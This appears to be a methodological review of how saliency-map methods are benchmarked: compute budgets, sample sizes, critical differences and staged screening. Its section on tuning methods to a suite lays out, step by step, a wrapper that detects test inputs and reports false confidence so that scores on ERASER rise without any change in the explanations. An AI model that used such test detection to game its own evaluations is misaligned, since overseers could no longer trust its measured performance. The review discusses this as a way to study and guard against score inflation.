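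The suite could still name a default for a stated use, which would help people who now choose by popularity. Both large comparisons do something similar. In LATEC, Klein and colleagues recommend trying Expected Gradients first, while Nishankar and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a generally reliable default that takes little compute for vision transformers, except those with linear attention. The recommendations differ partly because LATEC didn't test localization, which is Grad-CAM's main strength.

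### Tuning a method to the suite

Once a suite is public, developers can adjust their methods to score well on it. Hsia and colleagues don't object to this in principle, since benchmarks are meant to encourage it. It becomes a problem when a method's score improves without its explanations getting better.

Integrated gradients can score better on the deletion test when its baseline matches the value that replaces deleted pixels. A developer who knows that a suite replaces pixels with black could easily choose a black baseline, even for X-rays in which black pixels matter.

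The Pointing Game in Quantus has another loophole. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), which introduces a saliency method based on game theory, Quantus counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the highest score lies on the object. A map with the same score everywhere would therefore always get a hit. The rule also helps methods such as LIME and Kernel SHAP, which give whole patches the same score, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie for the highest. Picking one of the tied pixels at random removed most of these methods' advantage. Nishankar and colleagues also used Quantus, so LIME's localization scores in their study may be too high.

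Hsia and colleagues showed how far scores can rise without any change in the explanations. They used the text benchmark ERASER, which measures comprehensiveness, the fall in confidence without the highlighted words. They left the saliency methods alone and wrapped the classifier in a program that works as follows:

1. A detector decides whether the input is an original text, only the highlighted words, or the text without them.
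2. If the text is original, the classifier answers normally, so its predictions and the saliency maps stay the same.
3. If the highlighted words are missing, the program reports zero confidence in the original label.
4. If only the highlighted words are present, the program reports full confidence in that label.

On film reviews, the wrapper raised LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.38 to 0.82. For randomly highlighted words, comprehensiveness rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any real method scored without the wrapper. The wrapper requires control over the model, so it would not work in a suite that supplies its own trained models.

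In a second experiment, Hsia and colleagues passed a test without changing the classifier. The test, a set of metrics called EVAL-X, uses a separate model to check whether the highlighted words support the label. Hsia and colleagues highlighted the words most typical of the predicted label in the training data, without checking which words the classifier had used. With ten words per review, the separate model reached 83.7% accuracy, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass. Keeping the separate model secret would not have prevented cheating, because they also passed with 50 words or more when they chose the words using copies they had trained themselves.

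Evaluators can also tune the test instead of the method. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) compared LRP, the vanilla gradient and Kernel SHAP on a deletion test with 18 combinations of commonly used settings. On a set of small chest X-rays, each method came first under at least one combination. On ImageNet, the vanilla gradient came first in every comparison the paper printed, so changing the settings doesn't always change the winner.

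These experiments show that people could inflate the scores of saliency methods, but they don't show that any developer has done so on a public leaderboard. Inflation would be hard to detect from published scores alone, because a tuned method and a better method can get the same score.

To guard against tuned test settings, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every accepted combination of settings and averaging the ranks. This leaves less room for manipulation, but it takes much more computation, and someone still has to decide which settings to accept. Their average ranking also needs checking, because it places the vanilla gradient last on ImageNet, where it won all the printed comparisons. The combinations they didn't print may have reversed the order, or the ranks may be numbered backwards.

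A suite can also require each method to use the same configuration on every test. *Playing the network backward* reports separate "localization-selected" and "faithfulness-selected" versions of its method. The labels are accurate, but a reader who combined the best scores of both might credit the method with a result that neither version achieved. Klein and colleagues avoided tuning directly to the metrics by looking at the maps to choose each method's settings, but this may favour maps that merely look good.

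As a more general safeguard, developers could tune their methods on one set of images and models, and the suite could score them on another. The second set should include new kinds of test as well as new images, because a method that exploits the Pointing Game's rule for ties would do so on any image. Since Hsia and colleagues could imitate a hidden model, the suite should also apply any tuning procedure to random maps. If the random maps' scores rise as much as the real method's, the improvement doesn't come from better explanations.

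## What does it cost to run the missing evaluations?

Computing time does not explain most of the empty cells. Producing one saliency map for every combination of 11 methods, 1,000 images and eight networks takes about 31 hours on a single GPU. Some tests take far longer because they recompute the maps many times or train new networks. Part of the work is also human labour, which faster hardware does not reduce.

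### The cost formula

Suppose an evaluator runs several methods on $K$ networks with $n$ inputs each, and method $m$ takes $t_m$ seconds per map. The total time is

$$K\,n\sum_m \big[(1+R)\,t_m + P\,t_f\big]$$

Here $R$ is the number of extra maps the tests compute per input, $P$ is the number of model runs needed to score a map, and $t_f$ is the time per run. Sparseness needs no extra maps or model runs, so $R = P = 0$. For deletion, $P$ is the number of removal steps. For Max-Sensitivity, $R$ is the number of altered copies of each input.

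The time per map depends mainly on how many times the method runs the model. In the overview by Sarpong and Commey, the vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM each need one forward and backward pass through the network. SmoothGrad needs one for every noisy copy of the input, and integrated gradients needs one for every step along its path. RISE and LIME need a forward pass for every masked version of the input.

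### A worked budget

Nishankar and colleagues timed their methods and averaged the times over the networks. The table applies their timings to the 11 methods that run on all eight networks, with 1,000 images per network. The last column gives the extra time for Max-Sensitivity with three altered copies of each image.

| Method | Seconds per map | Hours for the maps | Extra hours for Max-Sensitivity |
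|---|---|---|---|
| Seven fastest methods together | 0.20 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| RISE | 0.67 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| LIME | 1.49 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| Occlusion | 11.01 | 24.5 | 73.4 |
| All 11 methods | 13.85 | 30.8 | 92.3 |

The seven fastest methods are SmoothGrad, input × gradient, Grad-CAM++, Grad-CAM, the vanilla gradient, Expected Gradients and VarGrad, which take 21 to 40 milliseconds each. Occlusion alone takes about four fifths of the total time. Assuming a GPU rents for $2 an hour, all 123 hours cost about $250.

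The two faithfulness tests also run the networks on altered images. Faithfulness Correlation makes 20 runs per map. Faithfulness Estimate replaces 448 of the 50,176 pixels at a time, so it makes 112. For 88,000 maps, the total is 11.6 million runs. The published timings don't cover these runs, which would take about 3 hours at 1 millisecond each or 32 hours at 10 milliseconds. They take the same time for every saliency method, whereas a robustness test reruns the method itself and so adds more time for slow methods.

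### How reliable are the timings?

The figure for SmoothGrad looks too low. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input, yet it is listed at 21 milliseconds, compared with 32 for a single vanilla gradient. Boggust and colleagues found that it multiplied the computing time by about 20, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) left it out of a runtime comparison because it was "extremely slow". Even if SmoothGrad and VarGrad each took 20 times as long as the vanilla gradient, the maps would take only 33 hours instead of 31.

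Occlusion's settings affect the compute needed much more, and Nishankar and colleagues don't give their patch size or step size. In LATEC, a patch of 50 × 50 pixels moves 25 pixels at a time, which gives 8 × 8 = 64 positions and requires 64 model runs. Moving it 12 pixels at a time would require 256. An evaluator could therefore avoid most of the runs by using larger steps, but would then be testing a coarser version of occlusion.

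Older measurements mostly have the same order of magnitude as the newer ones. On a ResNet-50 with default settings, Boggust and colleagues measured about 0.01 seconds for the vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM, 0.1 for integrated gradients and RISE, and 10 for LIME, Kernel SHAP and XRAI. They called the original version of SIS "prohibitively slow". *Extremal Contours* (2025) reports 0.020 seconds for Grad-CAM++ and 0.032 for Expected Gradients, which are close to the newer figures. Its figure for integrated gradients, 0.099 seconds, is about a fifth of the newer figure.

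Some papers also differ in what they time. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) processes as many images at once as memory allows and reports the average time per map, which can be much shorter than the wait for a single map. Timings from different papers are therefore good enough for planning a budget, but not for ranking methods by speed.

Evaluations take longer on large language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) timed eight methods on film reviews with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The times ranged from 0.31 seconds for attention weights to 45.2 seconds for Value Zeroing, which needs many runs with altered tokens. Producing one map with each of the eight methods takes 72 seconds in total, so 1,000 texts take 20 hours, compared with under four hours for 1,000 images on one of the image classifiers.

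### What LATEC must have computed

The checklist in the LATEC paper refers readers to its appendices for the amount of computing, but the appendices on maps and tests list the hardware and settings without total hours. Klein and colleagues computed the maps on one A100, a data-centre GPU, and ran the tests on one A100 per dataset.

We can still count the maps from the settings. For every image, the six robustness tests recompute the map 65 times: 20 for Continuity, five for Local Lipschitz Estimate and ten for each of the other four. Over images, volumes and point clouds, that adds up to about 1.26 million maps, nearly four times the 326,790 that Klein and colleagues stored, even though they tested only 50 inputs per dataset.

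With 65 extra maps per image instead of three, our 123-hour estimate would grow to about 2,030 hours, or 12 weeks on one GPU. The number of altered copies therefore affects GPU time far more than the number of faithfulness or complexity tests.

### Tests that train new networks

ROAR trains a new network after removing the most salient pixels, so its total training time is the number of methods × shares of pixels removed × repeats × the time for one training. In the original paper, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and share. With 11 methods and five shares, that makes 275 trainings for one network on one dataset. If each took a day on one GPU, the test would take that GPU about nine months.

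ROAR also needs saliency maps for the training images, and computing them can take as much computation as the training. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. Computing one map from each method takes 13.85 seconds per image, so the maps for a single network would take 205 days, compared with nine hours for Grad-CAM alone.

The amount of computation required has affected which results exist. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) planned to test eight methods at five shares with three repeats, or 120 trainings. That was too many for ImageNet, so it used the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 instead. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used CIFAR-10 for the same reason. ROAR is practical on small tables of data. The 200 trainings in *AGOP-IxG* (2026) took about seven hours on one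 A100, or about two minutes each.

The evaluations missing for XRAI differ greatly in how much time they need. At about 10 seconds per map on a ResNet-50, computing maps for 1,000 images takes just under three hours, and deletion and insertion can both use those maps. For ROAR, which is also missing, computing XRAI's maps on ImageNet would take 148 days before the first retraining could start.

ROAD is a substitute for ROAR that needs less computing. It replaces removed pixels with noisy averages of their neighbours, which makes the removal harder for the network to detect. Rong and colleagues found that skipping the retraining then changed the results little and saved up to 99% of the computing. Without retraining, ROAD also needs no saliency maps for the training images.

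The saving has limits. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that ROAD works only for images, because it relies on neighbouring pixels being similar. Klein and colleagues still applied ROAD to volumes and point clouds, but replaced the neighbours' average with random noise. ROAD also shares one of ROAR's faults. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), blurring a saliency map can change its score on either test, although blurring adds no information about the model.

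### Annotation and human subjects

Localization tests need people to mark the relevant regions of each image. The total time is the number of images × annotators × time per image. For example, two annotators who each spend ten minutes per image would need about 120 hours in total to mark the 361 images in the pancreatic tumour set of *Saliency-Bench*. Every later method can be tested with the same marks. Nishankar and colleagues reused existing outlines of the objects in ImageNet photographs in this way.

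Studies with human subjects are harder to share. If 20 people each spend half an hour with the maps of each method, 11 methods take 110 hours, and a twelfth takes another ten hours with new or returning participants. New participants may differ from the earlier ones, so the evaluator should retest at least one old method as a check. Nishankar and colleagues ran no human assessment and describe their scores as proxies for how well people can interpret the maps.

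### Code, settings and undefined cells

Before any test can run, someone has to make the method work with the model. Boggust and colleagues collected 11 methods from Captum, a Google library and three authors' own code, and wrote wrappers that let users call them all the same way. The wrappers are public, so nobody has to repeat that work.

LATEC required more extensive adaptation. Two of the transformers had unusual components, so Klein and colleagues had to write their own rules for passing relevance back through them. They also replaced some activation functions in their convolutional networks before training, because several methods are designed for outputs that are never negative. The methods therefore ran on networks that the researchers had partly adapted to them.

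Fair tuning also takes time. Klein and colleagues tuned visually, using five inputs per dataset. *AGOP-IxG* used default settings throughout, on the grounds that tuning a method for each use is impractical in automated systems. Defaults require no tuning time and treat every method alike, but they favour methods whose defaults happen to suit the data. Trying ten settings of each of our 11 methods on 50 images would take about two hours per network. That is half the time needed to compute the final maps, so computing time is not a good reason to skip tuning.

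More computing cannot fill every cell. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, has published rules for only one of the eight networks that Nishankar and colleagues used. Its software could have produced maps for the other seven with generic rules, but Nishankar and colleagues left those cells undefined because the results would not have represented AttnLRP. Captum's standard version of layer-wise relevance propagation ran on none of the eight. A cell can also be partly undefined. On MaxViT, Grad-CAM++ gave the same score to every pixel in 78 of 100 images, so the computing time for those images would produce maps that contain no information.

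New architectures keep adding cells to the grid. Evaluating the 11 methods on one more network takes about 15 hours, including the time to compute Max-Sensitivity, but the network may also need its own methods. *MambaLIFT* (2026) introduces a saliency method for VMamba, a vision network that uses a different mechanism from attention. Such a specialised method adds a column that mostly can't be filled, but the suite's maintainers still have to write and test code for it.

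### Where an evaluator can save

A new faithfulness, localization or complexity test can reuse stored maps, and LATEC's public dataset is meant for this. Our 88,000 maps fill 35 gigabytes at 224 × 224 pixels and 64 bits per score. Halving the precision would halve the space, but Klein and colleagues advise against it because it turned some of their maps into zeros and produced invalid scores. If the suite also stores the 264,000 maps of the altered images, a new robustness test that uses the same alterations needs almost no extra computation.

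The running time is proportional to the number of images. Using 50 images per network instead of 1,000 would cut the 123 hours to about six, but the scores would be less precise.

Dropping a duplicate test saves much computation only if the test is slow to run. Sparseness and similar complexity tests overlap heavily, but they take almost no time. Dropping two of the three relative stability tests in LATEC would save more, since each recomputes ten maps per input. On images, no method's rank differs by more than one place between the three, so keeping just one would cut the recomputed maps from 65 to 45 per input with little loss. But on volumes, LIME ranks 10th on one of them and 15th on the other two, so all three may be worth keeping there.

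*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) suggests reducing computation by using fewer steps in path methods, reusing intermediate results along the path, and grouping pixels before a deletion test. Reusing results leaves the map unchanged, but fewer steps can change the map and grouping pixels changes the test, so the evaluator has to report the number of steps and the grouping.

Evaluators can save time by first running the tests that could change which method a user chooses. Occlusion takes 11 seconds per map, so a user who needs maps within a second will not choose it, whatever its scores. Leaving it out saves 98 of the 123 hours. An evaluator can also run the faithfulness tests first and skip the robustness test for any method that does no better than random maps. The results table should give the reason for each skipped test, because a later reader might otherwise think the test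 was overlooked or that the method was left out of the ranking because it scored badly.

### Predicting missing scores

An evaluator could also estimate a missing score from the known ones. A simple model predicts the score of method $i$ on test $j$ as

$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all known scores, $a_i$ is how far the method usually lies above or below that average, and $b_j$ does the same for the test. For ranks, every test has the same average, so the prediction is just the method's average rank on the other tests.

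We can try this on LATEC's image results for LRP Attention, Expected Gradients and occlusion. If we hide each of their 33 faithfulness ranks in turn and predict it from the same method's other ten, the predictions are off by an average of 4.7 places out of 17. Always guessing ninth, the middle rank, gives the same average error. The metrics disagree unusually strongly about two of these methods, so the predictions would probably be more accurate for other methods.

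More refined models give more weight to similar tests. For the same three methods, the rank on Pixel Flipping differs from the rank on deletion by only two places on average. But we have little reason to run a test whose results we can predict well from another test.

Predicted scores are least reliable in the cases where an unexpected result would matter most. Grad-CAM averaged 0.96 in the Pointing Game on the six networks without linear attention. A model fitted only to those scores would have predicted about the same for EfficientViT-B2, where the real score was 0.55. A user who relied on that prediction would have picked one of the worst methods for that network.

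The empty cells in the published record are also not random, because authors often choose the tests for their own methods. Suppose a method would score 0.8 on the tests its authors chose and 0.4 on all the others. The known scores are all 0.8, so the model predicts about 0.8 for the empty cells too.

The usual check, hiding some known scores and comparing them with the predictions, would not reveal this error because the hidden scores come from the same favourable tests. To measure the real error, an evaluator has to run a random sample of the empty cells and compare the results with the predictions. Without this second check, predictions can help decide which cells to run next, but a suite should not rank methods by them.

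## With a fixed budget, is it better to add tests or to run each one more thoroughly?

Once each cell has a moderate number of images, a suite that compares many saliency methods usually gains more from extra models and different kinds of test than from more images. A user with a single task usually learns more from thorough testing on that task. Adding breadth, meaning more tests, models or datasets, shows whether a result holds elsewhere. Adding depth, meaning more inputs, repeats or settings for each test, or better annotation, makes each score more precise.

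### Two ways to spend about 400,000 scores

The two large comparisons computed similar numbers of scores but divided them very differently.

| | LATEC | Nishankar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency methods | 17 | 13 |
| Datasets | 9 | 1 |
| Network architectures | 9 | 8 |
| Metrics | 20 | 5 |
| Cells | 7,560 | 450 |
| Inputs per cell | 50 | 1,000 |
| Scores | 378,000 | 450,000 |

LATEC has 17 times as many cells as the newer study, but a twentieth as many inputs in each. The newer study's 450 cells come from applying five main metrics to 90 method–network pairs. It has about 189,000 scores if five of its eight networks were tested on only 50 images, as their Pointing Game scores suggest.

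LATEC could score many more inputs per test without computing new saliency maps. For each dataset, Klein and colleagues computed maps for up to 1,000 inputs and then sampled 50 of those inputs for scoring, so they scored only 18,900 of their 326,790 stored maps. Every test except those for robustness could use the other 94%.

Papers that introduce new methods differ just as much in how thoroughly they run each test. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compares variants of LIME on 100 ImageNet images, while *There is More to Attention* (2025) uses 5,000 for tests that alter the image. If scores varied equally from image to image in both papers, the averages in the larger experiment would be about seven times as precise.

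### What more images buy

An average over $n$ images has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the per-image scores. For Faithfulness Correlation, Nishankar and colleagues measured a typical $s$ of 0.234. The standard error is therefore 0.033 with 50 images and 0.007 with 1,000.

A similar formula gives the number of images an evaluator needs to detect a true difference $\delta$ between two methods. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs

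$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

images. A difference of 0.05 takes about 344 images and a difference of 0.02 about 2,150. With 50 images, the evaluator can reliably detect only differences of 0.13 or more. That is a lot for this metric, since the highest and lowest average scores in the whole study are only 0.16 apart.

The formula assumes that each method gets its own random sample of images. If both methods explain the same images, the evaluator can subtract one score from the other for each image and average the differences. This removes variation that the methods share, such as lower scores on images that are hard for both. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number of images is multiplied by $1-\rho$. At a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 344 to 172 in the first case and from 2,150 to 1,075 in the second.

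Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis for comparing language models. In his worked example, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by one third, but his formula gives a reduction of one half. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Wang in which pairing made comparisons several times more powerful. Saliency researchers can usually pair their scores without extra runs, because most already run every method on the same images.

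The standard error is less useful when a few images dominate the average. In a follow-up test on 100 images, Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM++ had an average Max-Sensitivity of 276 on EfficientViT-B1 but a median of 0.71. One image caused nearly all of the difference. Another sample of 100 might contain no such image or several, so the evaluator should report the median and the worst case as well as the average.

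### Twenty random changes or a hundred?

An evaluator can also make a test more thorough by repeating it on the same image. For Faithfulness Correlation, Klein and colleagues made 100 random changes per image, while Nishankar and colleagues made only 20 to save computing time.

If a saliency map is unrelated to the model's output, a correlation calculated from $K$ random changes varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{K-1}$. That is 0.229 for 20 changes and 0.101 for 100. The measured standard deviation between images was 0.234, so nearly all of that variation could be noise from making only 20 changes.

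A score for a single image is therefore almost worthless at this setting, but the trade was reasonable for averages. With 20,000 altered images, an evaluator can test 1,000 images with 20 changes each or 200 images with 100 changes each. If the variation is all noise of this kind, the standard error is 0.007 either way. The larger sample also represents the dataset better. Miller's formula for repeated measurements shows why this holds more generally:

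$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right)$$

Here $V_{\text{between}}$ is the true variation between images and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variation between repeats on one image. Adding repeats reduces only the second term, while adding images reduces both. Repeats make sense when producing a saliency map takes much longer than testing it, as with occlusion, because each new image needs a new map.

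The noise also limits the benefit of pairing if the evaluator draws new random changes for every method, because subtracting the methods' scores cannot remove noise they don't share. Using the same random changes for all methods should help, particularly when their maps are similar.

These figures give another reason to doubt the sample size on the five networks. Across those networks, the methods' average Faithfulness Correlation scores have a standard deviation of about 0.036. Chance alone would produce about 0.033 with 50 images, but only 0.007 with 1,000. Real differences that vary from network to network could also explain the spread. The released scores for individual images should settle the question.

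### What more images cannot buy

More images don't make eight networks representative of all networks. For Nishankar and colleagues, two average ranks had to be 5.34 places apart to count as reliably different. This threshold, called the critical difference, comes from the Nemenyi test, which Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends for comparing every method with every other:

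$$CD = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $k$ is the number of methods, $N$ is the number of networks and $q$ is a constant that grows slowly with $k$. For 11 methods $q$ is about 3.22. Halving the critical difference takes four times as many networks, or 32. The number of images does not appear in the formula.

Even if all eight networks ranked the 11 methods in exactly the same order, with perfectly precise scores, the test would not count the difference between the best method and the sixth-best as reliable. Reliably separating adjacent methods in that ranking would take 228 networks. More images help only indirectly, by reducing the random errors in each network's ranking that can hide consistent differences.

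Part of the problem is that the evaluator is comparing all 55 pairs of methods at once. A developer comparing only a new method with the ten others can use a less demanding test, which lowers the critical difference to 4.65. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* offers more powerful procedures for evaluators who need to compare every pair. If a researcher picks a single pair before seeing the scores, eight networks can be enough, because the probability that one of two equally good methods would win on all eight is only 2 in 256.

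The Pointing Game results for Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad show the same limit without ranks. Averaged over the eight networks, the two methods' scores are practically equal, at 0.875 and 0.874. But Grad-CAM won by 0.30 on MaxViT and lost by 0.37 on EfficientViT-B2, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.22 between networks. If we treat the networks as a random sample, the standard error of the average difference is

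$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{v}{n}\right)}$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation between networks and $v$ is the variance that comes from sampling images. For hit rates of about 0.875, $v$ is about 0.22 without pairing.

| Networks | Images per network | Maps per method | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 0.081 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.078 |
| 16 | 50 | 800 | 0.057 |
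| 32 | 50 | 1,600 | 0.041 |

Using 20 times as many images barely changes the result, whereas doubling the number of networks reduces the error by almost a third. That reduction depends on the new networks differing from one another as much as the first eight do, so a third size of EfficientViT would contribute much less than a new architecture. The evaluator should also report the results for each network, since an average difference of zero would hide both Grad-CAM's lead on MaxViT and its failure on EfficientViT-B2.

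Research on language models supports the same conclusion. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) examines HELM, a benchmark made up of many kinds of task, called scenarios. Removing examples within a scenario hardly changed the ranking of the models, and even the smallest number of examples tested was enough to sort them into groups of about two to five. Removing whole scenarios was riskier, because the results already depended too much on which scenarios HELM included. Saliency scores may be noisier than a language model's answers, so the exact numbers may not apply to saliency tests.

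### A case for depth: chest X-rays

Adding tests helps less when the question concerns a single task. A 2022 benchmark tested seven saliency methods on networks that detect ten findings in chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined the findings in a test set of 668 images. Three others independently marked the same findings, which gave the researchers a human score to compare with the methods' scores. They published the outlines for a separate set of 234 images under the name CheXlocalize.

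The benchmark was narrow. It ran all seven methods on one convolutional network and only three of them on two others. It used two localization tests, IoU and a version of the Pointing Game, for a total of 26 combinations, compared with LATEC's 7,560.

Grad-CAM generally located the findings best, but it still did considerably worse than the radiologists, which comparing the methods only with each other would not have shown. On average, its IoU was 24% lower than theirs (95% interval 18 to 30%) and its Pointing Game score was 29% lower. The radiologists' scores also suggest how well anyone could do on this task. Their highest average IoU for any finding was 0.72, because even experts draw the edges of a finding differently.

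The detailed outlines also let the researchers see where the maps failed. Grad-CAM did worse on findings that were small or had complex shapes. Its IoU was 76% below the radiologists' for lung lesions, but more than twice theirs for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Nishankar and colleagues had more images but no breakdown by category, so they could not tell whether their methods failed on small objects in particular.

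A large set of images can still include few cases of the finding that matters. One of the analyses had only 11 cases of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, so it provides little evidence about that condition. The 668 images also came from only 500 patients, and two images of the same patient usually provide less information than two images of different patients. In such cases, Miller recommends calculating the standard error from groups of related items. For one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, this made the standard error three times as large.

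As with any localization test, a poor score could be due to the network rather than the saliency method. The benchmark also covered only convolutional networks. Grad-CAM later failed on linear attention, which is a good reason to repeat the test before using Grad-CAM on a newer architecture.

Aksoy, who cites the benchmark, showed on skin photographs that the threshold for turning a saliency map into a region can change which method scores best. The X-ray researchers had earlier tried two ways of choosing the threshold and found no significant difference in how the maps compared with the radiologists' outlines. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) uses a more lenient test, which checks whether a map highlights any relevant part of an annotated region. Because evaluators can reuse existing outlines for tests like this, money spent on good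 annotation also makes it cheaper to add tests later.

Evaluations that need experts' time are rarely this thorough. Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, reviewed 42 studies from 2018 to 2023 in which medical professionals judged explanations of various kinds. Most of the studies used no more than ten specialists and showed each one no more than ten cases. In 29 studies, the researchers did not test for statistical significance, and in 16 they did not compare the explanation method with anything else. These studies would have gained more from a larger sample and a comparison than from another questionnaire item.

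### Screening first, then testing the survivors

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by testing every method briefly and then spending most of the budget on the best ones. Suppose the suite has 11 methods, eight networks and five tests. Using 1,000 images throughout takes 440,000 scores. A staged version could work as follows:

1. Run all 11 methods on all eight networks and all five tests, with 50 images each. This takes 22,000 scores, or 5% of the budget.
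2. Drop the methods that are clearly worse than the rest or no better than a random map.
3. Spend the remaining 418,000 scores on the survivors, using new images.

With four methods left, each cell could have about 2,600 images, enough to detect a difference of 0.02 in Faithfulness Correlation. Alternatively, the evaluator could test the four methods on 20 networks with 1,000 images each. The critical difference would then be 1.05 places, so a consistent gap of two places would be reliable. Most of that improvement comes from the additional networks. With four methods on the original eight networks, the critical difference would be 1.66 places on a scale of three places, which is proportionally no better than 5.34 on a scale of ten places.

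The number of scores is only a rough guide to cost, because slow methods such as occlusion take up most of the GPU time.

A brief screen may discard a good method. The table gives the probability that the better of two methods gets the lower average score, assuming the same standard deviation of 0.234 and no pairing.

| True difference | 50 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14% | below 0.1% |
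| 0.02 | 33% | 3% |

With a strict cut-off, such as keeping only the top four, luck would therefore often decide which methods are kept. *evalci* (2026) found the same problem in a public comparison of language models, where a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evaluator should drop a method only if its margin of error puts it clearly below the cut-off, even if that leaves six methods instead of four. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* suggests a similar approach, with more examples where models are hard to tell apart.

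Running each test on more images would not prevent a mistake caused by the choice of tests or networks. A screen that used only EfficientViT would discard Grad-CAM, even though Grad-CAM is among the best methods at localization on most other networks. The first stage therefore needs to include several architectures and at least one working test for each property the suite covers, even if each test uses fewer images.

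Settings can cause the same kind of mistake. Klein and colleagues checked whether different settings would change their results, but only for the five top-ranked methods, which is a form of staging. This check could show that a leading method depended on favourable settings, but not that a low-ranked method had suffered from poor ones. LIME would have been a good candidate for the check because it had only ten altered versions of each input.

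The second stage needs new images because the methods that score highest in a noisy first stage have usually been lucky. If all 11 methods were equally good and the standard error were 0.033, the highest score would still be about 0.05 above the average. Reusing the same images would leave that luck in the final scores.

The evaluator can also estimate how often the screen rejects good methods by picking one or two rejected methods at random and testing them as thoroughly as those that passed. If one of them does as well as the methods that passed, the cut-off was too strict and the other rejected methods are worth testing further.
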